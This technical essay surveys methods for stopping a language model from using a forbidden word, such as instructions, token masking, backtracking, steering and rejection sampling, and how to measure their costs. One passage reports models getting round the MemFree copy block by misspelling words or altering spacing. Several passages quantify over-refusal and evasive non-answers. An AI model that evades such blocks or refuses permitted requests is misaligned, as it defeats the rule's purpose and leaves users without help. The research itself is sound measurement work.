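Programs can waste fewer draws by keeping track of what failed. The method in Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, records every forbidden continuation it finds, including ones the model didn't choose, and removes their probability from later draws. The results still follow the conditioned distribution exactly. In a test on 1,034 questions that a model had to turn into database queries, plain resampling needed 2.06 draws per query and the new method needed 1.11. Both gave correct results about 58% of the time,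 compared with 52.5% for blocking, so staying close to the model's own distribution improved the answers here.

Parys and colleagues say the method works poorly when violations are scattered over many unrelated texts, because each failure then rules out very little. This is probably true of a banned word that can appear late in thousands of different sentences. Kim, Thonet and colleagues offer another option, which is to prompt or train a model to obey more often and then resample from it. This still guarantees obedience and takes fewer draws, but the outputs no longer follow the conditioned distribution exactly.

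In the test closest to banning a word, Melcer and colleagues used 25 prompts to ask Mistral-7B for short texts that avoided one vowel. People then rated the quality of the texts from 1 to 5.

| Method | Quality | Model runs per token of output |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted (always used the letter) | 4.68 | 1 |
| Blocking | 3.56 | 1 |
| Backing up part of the way after a violation | 4.52 | 4.2 |
| Starting over after each violation, avoiding known failures | 1.72 | 321 |

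Without the letter "i", the blocked model gave instructions for tying a "necktube" and measured it in "unches". It had started words it couldn't finish. Letting it back up and choose different words recovered most of the lost quality with about four times the computation. Starting over is meant to sample from the exact conditioned distribution, but it scored worst because Melcer and colleagues stopped it after 2,000 model runs, often when it had written only a word or two. Only four people rated the texts, and each text got a single score. A ban on a whole word should also do less damage than a ban on a vowel, which appears in almost every sentence.

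### Distance is not usefulness

The formula measures how much the distribution changes, and a change can be an improvement. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) makes this point about formatting rules: removing invalid continuations raises the probability of a correct answer that obeys the rule. Banning a word can also improve answers. Suppose a model wrongly answers "purple" half the time and gives the right color 40% of the time. Conditioning on not answering "purple" changes the distribution by 1 bit and raises the share of right answers to 80%.

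An answer can comply with a constraint and still be wrong, so Reddy and colleagues treat usefulness as separate from compliance. In their example, a blocked model asked to solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 returned 27 in perfect format, but the correct answer is 14. Letting a small model write a free draft before the formatted answer raised its accuracy on school math problems from 15.2% to 39.0%, with the same format enforced in both cases.

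The formula gives the same cost whether or not a question has a good substitute answer. If a model uses the word "purple" in 98% of its answers both when asked what red and blue make and when asked for the title of Alice Walker's novel, the unavoidable cost is 5.6 bits in each case. Conditioning may leave mostly answers like "violet" to the paint question, but for the novel it can leave only wrong titles, descriptions of the book and statements that the model can't give the title.

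## Measuring the cost beyond the minimum

The unavoidable cost on a prompt is −log₂(1−*p*), where *p* is the probability that the unrestricted model would break the rule on that prompt. To measure a method's cost beyond this minimum, a tester has to try several kinds of prompt. The protocol below tests the rule against "purple" by giving the unrestricted model and each restricted model the same four groups of prompts.

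### Four groups of prompts

| Group | Example | What a bad result reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The answer needs the word | Which US medal goes to soldiers wounded in combat? | How the model fails when it can't both obey and answer fully |
| The prompt contains the word, but the answer need not | Why do purple carrots stain your hands? | The model reacts to the word in the request |
| Nearby requests without the word | How does lilac differ from lavender? | The effect has spread from the word to the subject |
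| Unrelated tasks | What is 17 × 24? | The method has damaged the model in general |

Some prompts are easy to put in the wrong group. A request to proofread "The purple curtains was new" belongs with the medal question because the corrected sentence must contain the word. "What color do red and blue make?" is a nearby request because "violet" answers it, even though the unrestricted model will usually output "purple". To avoid such mistakes, someone should write an acceptable answer to every prompt before the test, leaving out the word wherever possible. The tester should also run the unrestricted model several times on each prompt to estimate *p*.

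On the medal question, the violation rate shows whether the method works where the model is most likely to break the rule. The refusal rate means little, because declining may be the best the model can do. An ordinary answer key doesn't help either, since it lists "Purple Heart" as the answer and would mark every reply that follows the rule wrong. It's better to separate honest replies from false ones. A model that describes the medal and explains that it can't give the name has done well, while one that answers "the Bronze Star" has misled the user.

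For the carrot question, any refusal is over-refusal, so the refusal rate is the main measure. Violations also matter, because models often repeat the words of a question in their answers. Response length is easy to measure as well, and would have exposed the blank and very short replies from some of the PPO models in the Purple Problem. But length alone doesn't show whether an answer is good, because a shorter answer can be better and a long one can still avoid the question.

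Testing nearby requests requires judging the quality of the responses and counting how often the model writes "violet" or "lilac". A model that has lost only the word "purple" should use these synonyms more than before, so even an unchanged count can be a sign of damage. Separate tests are needed to tell whether a model that scores poorly has lost its knowledge of lilac or only stopped expressing it.

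Programs can score tasks unrelated to the prohibition, for example by checking arithmetic answers or running code. The tasks must be hard enough that the unrestricted model sometimes fails, or a small loss of ability may not show up in the scores. Violations will be rare on these tasks with or without enforcement, so a low violation rate is not evidence that enforcement works.

Divergence from the unrestricted model is also most informative on unrelated tasks. To estimate it, the tester samples answers from the restricted model, divides each answer's probability under that model by its probability under the unrestricted model, and averages the base-2 logarithms of these ratios. Subtracting the unavoidable cost leaves the excess. On arithmetic the unavoidable cost is close to zero, so almost all the divergence is excess. On the medal question the subtraction is unreliable because *p* is hard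 to estimate from a small sample. If all 20 answers sampled from the unrestricted model contain "purple", *p* could be 0.9 or 0.999, which would make the unavoidable cost 3.3 or 10 bits.

### Replies that avoid the question

A refusal rate doesn't count replies that neither refuse nor answer. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) put a sentence about the user's anxiety or distress before harmless requests. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, then refused more often, and sometimes offered sympathy without doing the task. The researchers identified how emotional wording shifted the models' activations toward refusal, and reversed that shift while the models ran. They sorted the replies to 128 harmless emotional requests into direct answers, sympathetic answers, sympathetic deflections and refusals, and counted both kinds of answer as substantive.

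| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive answers before the correction | 98 of 128 | 110 of 128 |
| Substantive answers after | 112 of 128 | 119 of 128 |
| No substantive answer, before and after | 23.4%, 12.5% | 14.1%, 7.0% |
| Average refusal rate, before and after | 21.4%, 7.3% | 22.9%, 7.3% |

After the correction both models had the same refusal rate, but Llama left 12.5% of requests without a substantive answer. Its refusal rate had missed many of the failures. Qwen's refusal rate before the correction was wrong in the other direction, since it was well above the share of requests that went unanswered. Some of the replies it counted as refusals must have contained real answers. (The refusal rates are averages over three sets of requests with equal weight, but no other weighting would close either gap.)

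The same experiments show why the protocol should include unrelated tasks. One variant of the correction cut Llama's refusals to 1.56%, compared with 7.3% for the final version. But it also cut the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, from 58.4% to 24.1%. Guessing would score about 25%, since each question has four options.

Miao and colleagues were removing refusals, but a test of the purple rule, which is a prohibition, would get the same kind of reply. The trained model in the Purple Problem neither refused nor named the color when it called the mixture of red and blue "intermediate between the two".

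A scale of how much of the request a reply fulfills would catch this. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) uses four levels: nothing the user asked for, an alternative the model chose, part of what the user asked for, or all of it. "Violet" would count as full, and "intermediate between the two" as partial at best. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, recommend a separate category for replies that open with a disclaimer and then answer. This category would fit replies in which a model says it can't use a certain word and then gives a good answer without it.

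Searching for phrases like "I can't" is a poor way to find refusals. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) describes a check of 160 replies in which a phrase search caught only 46 of the 80 refusals, though it wrongly flagged just one other reply. The search also counted incoherent repetition as compliance, so a broken model could appear never to refuse. Kashif and colleagues found 91 refusals in one set of replies, but only 71 when their program failed to recognize curly apostrophes. All 20 missed refusals came from prompts about North Koreans, so the error reduced the ratio of refusals on those prompts to refusals on prompts about Americans from 1.76 to 1.15.

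### Errors by the judge

Most researchers now use another language model to classify the replies, which catches more evasions but adds its own errors. For *PowerBench* (2026), two AI judges classified the same 2,880 replies and differed on whether 151 of them were refusals. In 133 of those, only the judge the researchers had adopted labeled the reply a refusal. Switching judges would have lowered the refusal rate by four percentage points, twice the size of a rise from 1% to 3%.

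Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct for such errors. Let *s* be the share of real refusals that the judge catches and *f* the share of answers that it wrongly calls refusals. If the true refusal rate is *r*, the judge will on average report

*r* · *s* + (1 − *r*) · *f*

Suppose the judge catches 90% of refusals (*s*) and wrongly flags 2% of answers (*f*). True refusal rates of 1% and 3% would then appear as 2.9% and 4.6%. To recover the true rate, the tester subtracts *f* from the reported rate and divides the result by *s* − *f*. The tester estimates *s* and *f* from a sample of replies that people have also labeled.

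The correction can fail if the judge makes different errors on the two models. A restricted model may write stilted answers that the judge mistakes for refusals. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of the unrestricted model's answers and 4% of the restricted model's, two models with a true refusal rate of 1% will appear two points apart. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions using real judges whose accuracy differed greatly between the two models. Applying one model's correction to both could give a confident result with the wrong sign. People therefore need to label a sample of replies from each model.

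A judge of quality can also react to the forbidden word itself. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward signal meant to encourage a nerdy personality during training. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. If a judge similarly favored "purple", every answer that avoided the word would lose points, and enforcement would seem to damage text that was fine. A judge that knew the rule might instead mark down the unrestricted model for each use of the word, which would hide a real loss of quality in the restricted model. Withholding the rule from the judge and counting violations with a program is safer.

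Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) show one way to test this in *Safer or Luckier?*. They asked 11 AI judges which of two texts was safer. The texts were identical except for an apology added to the start of one, so the right verdict was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the text with the apology by a net 97 percentage points, while Command R preferred the one without it by 49. Those judges are old now, and newer ones resist some of these cues better. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that LLM judges from 2026 hardly ever changed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

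For the purple rule, the pairs could be sentences such as "Amethysts are purple" and "Amethysts are violet", presented in both orders. Purple and violet aren't quite the same color, so the test needs sentences in which people find the two words equally good. Lukassen and colleagues also sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the verdicts that changed by chance, which would be sensible here too.

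### Comparing methods at the same violation rate

A weak method will often look cheap because it does so little. Take two invented methods. Method A has a violation rate of 1% and refuses 3% of allowed requests. Method B has a violation rate of 8% and refuses only 1%. Someone who looked only at refusals would choose B, but B can be made stricter:

| Invented example | Violation rate | Over-refusal |
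|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1% | 3% |
| Method B, weak setting | 8% | 1% |
| Method B, medium setting | 3% | 3% |
| Method B, strong setting | 1% | 6% |

When both methods have a violation rate of 1%, B refuses twice as many allowed requests as A. Matched enforcement means comparing the methods only at the same violation rate, whether 1% or another rate that both can reach. The tester should measure this rate on prompts that tempt the model to use the prohibited word, because nearly every setting would appear to match on arithmetic prompts.

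Two settings of one method can have the same violation rate and different costs, so a comparison between methods can depend on which setting the researcher picks. Running each method at many settings avoids this problem. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) does this for unlearning, with settings that range from barely changing the model to reaching the target level of forgetting. For the purple rule, the tester plots one point per setting, with the violation rate on the horizontal axis and a cost, such as over-refusal, on the vertical axis. The tester then deletes any point if another setting of the same method does better on one measure and no worse on the other. The remaining points form the method's trade-off curve, also called a Pareto frontier.

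To compare two methods, the tester checks which curve is lower at the chosen violation rate. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how many violations are tolerable. Each cost needs its own graph, since a method can add few refusals but still do a lot of harm to arithmetic.

Measuring the effects of a correction at several strengths can also help in choosing a setting. Miao and colleagues did this and found that on Qwen3-8B, most of the reduction in refusals had occurred by a strength of 10. Higher strengths reduced refusals only a little more and reduced general ability considerably. On Llama-3.1-8B, general ability stayed largely stable over the range they tried.

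When a tester tries dozens of settings, a few will do well by luck. The tester should therefore choose settings using one set of prompts and report results on another.

### How many prompts to use

The three DPO models in the Purple Problem had no violations in 285 prompts, but their true violation rate could still be about 1%. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no violations is (1−*r*)²⁸⁵, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 1.05%. This 95% upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of prompts, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a violation. Matching violation rates is also imprecise with so few prompts. Three violations in 285 prompts is an observed rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 3%.

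Detecting a small rise in refusals takes more prompts than that. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the refusal rates of the unrestricted and restricted models. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each model needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*r*₁(1−*r*₁) + *r*₂(1−*r*₂)] / (*r*₂−*r*₁)²

prompts. For a rise from 1% to 3% this comes to about 765 for each group of prompts in the protocol. That number assumes the two models get different prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both models the same prompts and analyzing the difference on each one, because models tend to find the same questions hard. In the best case the restricted model refuses everything the unrestricted model refused, plus another 2% of the prompts, and about 385 prompts are enough.

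| Refusals rise from 1% to | Different prompts for each model | Same prompts, best case |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,315 | 775 |
| 3% | 765 | 385 |
| 5% | 280 | 190 |

The formula is approximate when refusals are this rare, so it's wise to add a margin. At 765 prompts per group, a sweep of ten settings takes 30,600 replies for each method. Running the sweep on fewer prompts and using the full number only for the settings that appear to match would reduce that total.

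Sampling the same prompt many times doesn't solve the problem, because a model that refuses a prompt once will probably refuse it again. Twenty answers to each of 50 prompts make 1,000 replies, but with a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same prompt, they carry about as much information as 95 independent replies. Miller advises averaging the answers to each prompt and then computing the error from the variation between prompts. Repeated samples still reduce the noise from the model's random choices and help to estimate *p*.

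Similar prompts can make a result look more precise than it is. When Miller accounted for questions that shared a reading passage, the standard error on one test tripled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, keeping all paraphrases of a question together. The Purple Problem's questions may need similar treatment, since ChatGPT wrote them in batches on only 17 subjects. If many are near-copies, zero violations in 285 would be consistent with a true violation rate somewhat above 1%.

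## Forbidding a word by instruction or by blocking it

The simplest way to forbid a word is to instruct the model in the prompt not to use it, but the model may use it anyway. Blocking the word's tokens is more reliable but can also stop the model from writing permitted words. Researchers have also tried steering, which changes the model's activations to make the word less likely. Most of the evidence comes from small open models, and larger ones may comply more often and write better under the same restrictions.

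### Telling the model not to say it

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how often an instruction not to use a word fails. Rana tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 prompts, such as "The capital of France is ___", that each have one natural one-word answer. Each prompt had two versions. Both asked for exactly one English word, and the restricted version also named the expected answer and told the model not to use it.

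Rana first calculated the probability that the model would give the expected word without the instruction. For one-word answers, this probability is the *p* in the formula for the unavoidable cost. The model then answered each restricted prompt 16 times, for a total of 40,000 answers.

| Probability of the word without the instruction | Prompts | Answers that used it despite the instruction |
|---|---|---|
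| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

In the bottom row, the instruction still cut use of the word by roughly half, but it failed most often where the word was the most natural answer. Individual prompts varied widely around these averages, so a high *p* is only a rough warning about any one prompt.

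The test was unusually hard to pass. Rana kept a prompt only if an AI judge that hadn't seen the expected answer gave the same answer and found little ambiguity in the question. That left few good alternatives to the forbidden word, and the one-word limit ruled out descriptions such as "the city on the Seine". To obey, the model often had to give a wrong or useless answer. Violations should be rarer in ordinary writing, where a model can use a synonym or rephrase the sentence.

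Naming the forbidden word in the instruction can also make the model more likely to use it. Rana had the model answer each restricted prompt once more, always choosing its most likely token, and counted the prompt as a failure if the forbidden word still appeared. This happened on 624 of the 2,500 prompts. The instruction had raised the word's probability in 27% of these failures, compared with 13% of the successes. Part of that gap follows from the definition of failure, because the word is more likely to appear if the instruction raised its probability.

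The most informative results are from the 1,004 prompts in the top row of the table. With the instruction, the word's probability fell by an average of 2 percentage points in the 942 successes and rose by an average of 41 in the 62 failures, for an overall average rise of a little under one point. Naming the word may not have caused this rise, because any added sentence can shift a model's predictions, and a word that starts near zero has little room to move except up. Rana compared only the two versions and did not test an unrelated sentence in place of the instruction, which would have shown how much of the effect comes from naming the word.

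Rana suggests leaving the word out of the instruction, for example by writing "Do not mention any cities" instead of "Do not say Paris", but didn't test this. Even if the broader wording improved compliance, it would also forbid London and Rome, which the original rule allows.

Rana also looked for the point inside the model where answers that obey the instruction diverge from answers that break it. The model attended more to the named word than to the words "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this can't explain the difference. The difference appeared in the last six of the model's 28 layers. There, the attention parts of the layers, which bring in information from elsewhere in the text, eventually lowered the forbidden word's score, while the feed-forward parts, which process each position separately, raised it. In failures, the feed-forward parts raised the score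 more and the attention parts lowered it less.

Rana's intervention supported this account. On prompts where the model had obeyed, Rana replaced the activations near the end of the model with those from the unrestricted version, which raised the forbidden word's probability by an average of 24 percentage points. Replacing them in any of the first 18 layers changed almost nothing. In this model, the instruction seems to take effect in the late layers or not at all. Rana tested only one model and only one-word answers, and the late layers of a larger model writing paragraphs may behave differently.

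*When Thinking Fails* (2025) reports that reasoning before answering tends to help models meet exact requirements on words and characters, but often leads them to add explanations or translations that break a constraint. Each added sentence gives the model another chance to use a forbidden word.

### Blocking the right tokens

Blocking a token, also called logit masking, sets the token's logit to minus infinity. This bans exactly the intended word only if the word always appears as one token and that token never appears in any other word.

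Many words fail this test. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a model may write as the two tokens "cat" and "atonic". A program that masks the first token also blocks "cat" and every other word that begins with that token. The program could instead mask "atonic" only when it follows "cat". The model could then still write "cat", but if it had done so on its way to "catatonic", it would have to finish the word some other way. The model in Melcer and colleagues' vowel test wrote "necktube" for this reason.

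A mask can also miss the forbidden word, because the same word can be split into tokens in several ways. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) note that "unbelievable" can be a single token or the sequence "un", "bel", "ievable". Vocabularies also often contain separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space. When the researchers asked open models to replace marked words in news articles, the models sometimes wrote the same word again in different tokens. Masking the tokens that had produced these false replacements cut the share of false replacements to between about 0% and 5%, depending on the model, but the models still produced some unchanged words through other token sequences.

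A ban on "purple" has the same weakness, although Ayoobi and colleagues weren't studying prohibitions. Masking the token for "purple" would leave available the capitalized form, the form with a space in front, and splits such as "pur" and "ple". A program can avoid listing every form by checking the text instead of the tokens.

The backtracking sampler that Paech and colleagues built lets the model write until it completes a forbidden string. The sampler then returns to the string's first token, lowers that token's probability at that position, and draws again. The token "cat" remains available everywhere else, but at that position the model can't write "cat" or any other word starting with the same token, even if one would have fitted. Like ordinary blocking, backtracking keeps the words before the forbidden one, so the output can change more than necessary.

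The sampler has a strength setting, *s*, between 0 and 1, and it multiplies the probability of a banned word's first token by 10^(−10*s*). At full strength, this divides the probability by ten billion. Lower settings allow the word when nothing else fits. Paech and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for an essay on tapestry weaving while "tapestry" is on the banned list. The model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next best token, "Mural", a probability of 0.0005. With *s* at 0.2, the probability of "Tapestry" falls to 0.0099. The sampler also discards any token less than a tenth as likely as the best one, which removes "Mural", so the model still writes "Tapestry".

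With *s* set to 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of the banned phrases from ordinary stories but allowed them when the prompt explicitly asked for them. This setting allows some violations in order to avoid nonsense. It suits a house style that aims to use a word less, but not a legal requirement, because users can still get the forbidden word by asking for it.

Backtracking also slowed the sampler, by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues describe these as worst cases, and a ban on one uncommon word would cause few restarts. Masking first tokens is faster, but it ruins the writing when the list has thousands of patterns.

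### Blocking the first choice at every word

A single forbidden word may come up so rarely that its effect on a model's other abilities is hard to detect. In *Decoding-Level Taboo*, Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026) tested a much broader restriction. Whenever the model's most likely token would start a new word, their program masks it, and the model uses the second most likely token instead. Stricter settings mask the top two, four or eight candidates. The program doesn't restrict how the model finishes a word it has started. The prompt doesn't mention the restriction, so failure to understand an instruction can't explain the results.

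Kamijo and colleagues measure the force of each intervention by its injected surprisal:

Δ*S* = log₂ *P*(first choice) − log₂ *P*(token used instead)

Both probabilities come from the model before masking. In the paint example from the opening section, at *T* = 1, masking "purple" (64.4%) makes the model write "violet" (23.7%), so the injected surprisal is 1.44 bits. This is close to the 1.49 bits of KL divergence for the same block, but the two measures can differ greatly. If the blocked word has a probability of 0.51 and its replacement 0.49, the injected surprisal is only 0.06 bits, but the KL divergence is 1.03 bits because the block removes about half the distribution. Injected surprisal therefore measures only how much less probable the replacement was than the blocked word.

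The main test used GSM8K, a set of school math problems that take several steps to solve. For each model, Kamijo and colleagues took the problems it solved without masking and counted how many it still solved with masking. They compared base models, trained only to predict text, with versions further trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base, first choice masked | Instruction-tuned, first choice masked | Instruction-tuned, top eight masked |
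|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 48% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15% | 45% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 16% | about 5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 90% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59% | 93% | 74% |

Instruction tuning helped every model here, including Llama-3.1-70B, except the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. In the Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families, the tuned models solved more problems than the base models despite higher injected surprisal per intervention, so the benefit didn't come from milder interventions.

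Llama-3.1-8B often failed because it lost track of the problem, and rarely because of a single arithmetic error. On one problem it rewrote 216 as 200+16, then 200+10+6, then 200+10+5+1, and kept going until it ran out of space. Masking also made answers longer, by about 40% on average in its mildest form.

These figures are very weak evidence of how many correct answers a model would lose if one word were banned. The program may force close to 100 substitutions in a 100-word solution, while a ban on "purple" would usually force none. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B that loses half its correct answers under this treatment might lose none under a narrow prohibition. The experiment is more useful for showing which substitutions do the most damage.

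Scores dropped most on code. On HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks, almost every model's score fell to zero. Python has no synonym for "def" or "return", so masking one of these words breaks the program. The models did better on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, where Llama-3.1-8B kept about half of its correct answers. Results on the multiple-choice exam MMLU mean little, because the masking blocks the letter the model was about to give as its answer. A test of the purple rule would have the same flaw if it included a multiple-choice question with "purple" as the correct option.

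Where in a word the program intervenes matters even more. In a smaller test with 100 math problems, Kamijo and colleagues masked the top two candidates inside words instead of at word starts, and accuracy fell to 1–5% in all four model families. Gemma-3-12B solved 1% of the problems with masking inside words and 81% with masking at word starts, even though masking at word starts injected more surprisal. This is good evidence that a program enforcing a word ban should return to the start of the word rather than block its last piece.

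### Blocking copied text

Companies already use blocking to stop models from reproducing text they have memorized. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called MemFree. Before the model adds a token, a program checks whether that token would complete a sequence of, say, ten tokens that occurs in the training data. If so, the program masks the token and the model picks another. To search hundreds of gigabytes quickly, the program uses a compact index called a Bloom filter. The filter never misses a sequence it has stored, but it occasionally flags one it hasn't stored and blocks harmless text.

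Memorized text is an extreme case of the problem Rana studied, because the model may be almost certain of the next word. MemFree changes only that word, not the words before it, and the model often returns to the original text. Ippolito and colleagues found that models got past the block by misspelling a word, changing the spacing or writing "&" for "and". These outputs obey the rule as written but are still copies, now with errors.

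Ippolito and colleagues reported that MemFree didn't reduce performance on other tasks. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, did find reduced performance on questions about the protected articles themselves, where the block acts most often. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on two collections of news stories and measured the longest passage it copied from the original continuation of a story. They also scored its answers to factual questions by word overlap with the correct answers.

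| Method | Longest copy, *New York Times* articles | Answer score | Longest copy, CNN and *Daily Mail* articles | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 542 characters | 47.9% | 314 characters | 27.7% |
| Instruction | 542 characters | 44.2% | 575 characters | 27.4% |
| MemFree | 73 characters | 45.0% | 164 characters | 25.8% |
| Rewriting | 54 characters | 47.8% | 50 characters | 27.7% |

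The instruction, a system prompt like those companies use to discourage copying, reduced copying slightly on average but did not shorten the longest copy, and it lowered the answer scores. MemFree made the copies much shorter, but it lowered the scores by about two or three points and damaged the prose. In one blocked sentence, a storm "is forecast to approach Bermuda", with a stray space where the model had apparently been about to add "ed". The rest of the sentence was unchanged, so the block added an error without making the text much less of a copy.

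Zhang and colleagues' rewriting method finds copied passages in a finished answer and asks a model to rewrite the answer without them, several times if necessary. Because the model can change the whole sentence, it doesn't get stuck halfway through a phrase. It can also keep a long name such as "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", which MemFree may break up. But keeping that name violates a rule against copying any string of more than 50 characters. To guarantee compliance, the system has to withhold the answer when rewriting fails. Withholding removed every copy over that length and lowered the average relevance of the answers on the *New York Times* articles from 2.9 to 2.6 out of 5.

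### Three methods in a game of Taboo

*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of instruction, blocking and steering. It uses 194 cards from an Italian edition of Taboo, a board game in which a player describes a target word without using a short list of forbidden words. The forbidden words are the most obvious clues, so every card tempts the player to use them. The game also provides a way to measure the quality of a description, by whether someone else can guess the target from it.

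Two open models, Gemma-3-4B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote descriptions of up to 30 words. In the unrestricted condition, they received only the target. In the instruction condition, they also received a list of forbidden words and an instruction to avoid those words and any others with the same root.

Blocking took two forms, a fixed mask and backtracking. The mask banned every token that overlapped with the beginning of a forbidden word or its root, throughout the description. This could block unrelated words. The card for "accipicchia", an exclamation of surprise, forbids the phrase "per la miseria". Since the phrase contains "per" and "la", Italian for "for" and "the", the mask banned 2,171 tokens, including the start of "larghezza" ("width"). On average, it banned 469 tokens per card, out of a vocabulary of about 262,000. Backtracking let the model complete a word, compared its root with the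 forbidden ones, and returned to the word's first token if they matched.

To steer Gemma, Candussio and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find which feature was most active when the model processed each forbidden word. While Gemma generated text, they pushed its activations away from the average direction of those features. The prompt didn't mention the forbidden words.

To score the descriptions, each of the two models read them without seeing the target or the forbidden words. A description passed if the target's first token was among the ten tokens the judge thought most likely to come next. This is an easier test than naming the target outright, and the judges still failed it most of the time. The results for Gemma's descriptions were:

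| | Unrestricted | Instruction | Fixed mask | Backtracking | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed all the rules | 34.0% | 91.2% | 98.5% | 96.4% | 55.7% |
| Used a forbidden word | 52.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0% | 31.4% |
| Used only a related form | 12.3% | 4.6% | 0% | 0% | 11.9% |
| Gave away the target | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| Passed with Gemma as judge | 24.7% | 11.3% | 17.5% | 17.0% | 21.1% |
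| Passed with gpt-oss as judge | 9.3% | 3.6% | 7.7% | 8.8% | 5.7% |

The instruction worked far better here than in Rana's test, cutting the use of forbidden words from 52.1% to 2.6%. Gemma-3-4B is an even smaller model than the one Rana used, so the task probably explains much of the difference, because a 30-word description leaves room for other clues.

Yet the instructed descriptions were harder for both judges to guess from than the blocked ones. Violations can't explain this, because the instructed descriptions contained more forbidden words, which should have made guessing easier. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the instruction made the model too cautious, while blocking pushed it toward more precise paraphrases. The differences are small, at 22 cards against 33 or 34 with Gemma as judge, but they are in the same direction for both judges. The instruction may therefore have harmed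 this model's descriptions more than blocking did, even though an instruction edits neither the weights nor the logits.

The fixed mask seems to have done little harm, even though it banned many tokens unnecessarily. Descriptions written with it were about as easy to guess from as those written with backtracking. Short descriptions may not need most of the banned words, and losing the Italian for "the" would probably do more harm to a longer text.

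Blocking had a more obvious side effect on gpt-oss-20b, which wrote the target itself more often than it did under the instruction. The prompt didn't tell the models to avoid the target. With reasoning turned off, gpt-oss wrote it in 17.5% of its blocked descriptions, 12.9% of its unrestricted ones and 3.1% of its instructed ones. With reasoning turned on, the rate was 7.7% with the fixed mask, 12.4% with backtracking and 2.1% under the instruction. Writing the target loses the game, even though the target isn't on the list of forbidden words. It can also make a bad description look good to a judge, so the guessing scores for gpt-oss's blocked descriptions are hard to interpret.

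Reasoning made the instruction much more effective. It raised the share of cards on which gpt-oss obeyed all the rules from 72.2% to 97.4%, and reduced its use of forbidden words from 16.0% to 1.0%. It also made the model somewhat less reliable, because on 1% of cards the model reached its 2,048-token limit before writing a description.

### Does steering preserve the meaning?

With Gemma as judge, the steered descriptions passed more often than the blocked ones, 21.1% against about 17%. Candussio and colleagues conclude that blocking takes away words the model needs, while steering leaves the ideas behind those words intact. A simpler explanation is that steering often left in the forbidden words, which are the best clues on the card and make the target easier to guess. They remained in 31.4% of the steered descriptions, and another 11.9% contained a related form.

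A rough calculation supports the simpler explanation. About 64% of the unrestricted descriptions contained a forbidden word or a related form, compared with 43% of the steered ones and none of the blocked ones. If the pass rate depended only on this share and rose linearly from the blocked descriptions to the unrestricted ones, the steered descriptions would pass about 22% of the time with Gemma as judge, close to the actual 21.1%. With gpt-oss as judge, they would pass about 9% of the time, but only 5.7% did, a lower rate than for either form of blocking. The Gemma results therefore show no sign that steering preserved more meaning, and the gpt-oss results suggest that it preserved less.

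The straight line is only an assumption, and a direct test would be better. Researchers could score descriptions only for cards where both steering and blocking produced one that obeyed the rule. They could also strengthen the steering until it produced as few violations as blocking, then compare the descriptions.

Steering also often changed the language of the text. In the part of the study where people did the guessing, 44.8% of the steered descriptions switched out of Italian, usually into English, French or Spanish, compared with 6.3% of the blocked descriptions and none of the instructed ones. A switch is a serious problem for someone who asked for Italian. It may also have made steering look better at avoiding forbidden words than it was, because a description in English can express a forbidden Italian word without containing it.

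Eight people guessed the target from 24 of 63 blocked descriptions (38.1%), 9 of 29 steered ones (31.0%) and 15 of 64 instructed ones (23.4%). Blocking also ranked above instruction in the judges' results for Gemma's descriptions, but the human study used so few descriptions that the gap could be due to chance. The steering result is even less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 17% to 49%. The comparison also mixes models, since all the steered descriptions came from Gemma and many of the others came from gpt-oss.

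People did far better with clues from other people. They guessed 95% of the targets from spontaneous spoken descriptions and 85% from carefully written ones. Speakers had the advantage of adjusting their clues as they went along, but they also broke the rules more often. Only 82.1% of the spoken descriptions avoided all the forbidden words and related forms, compared with 97.5% of the written ones.

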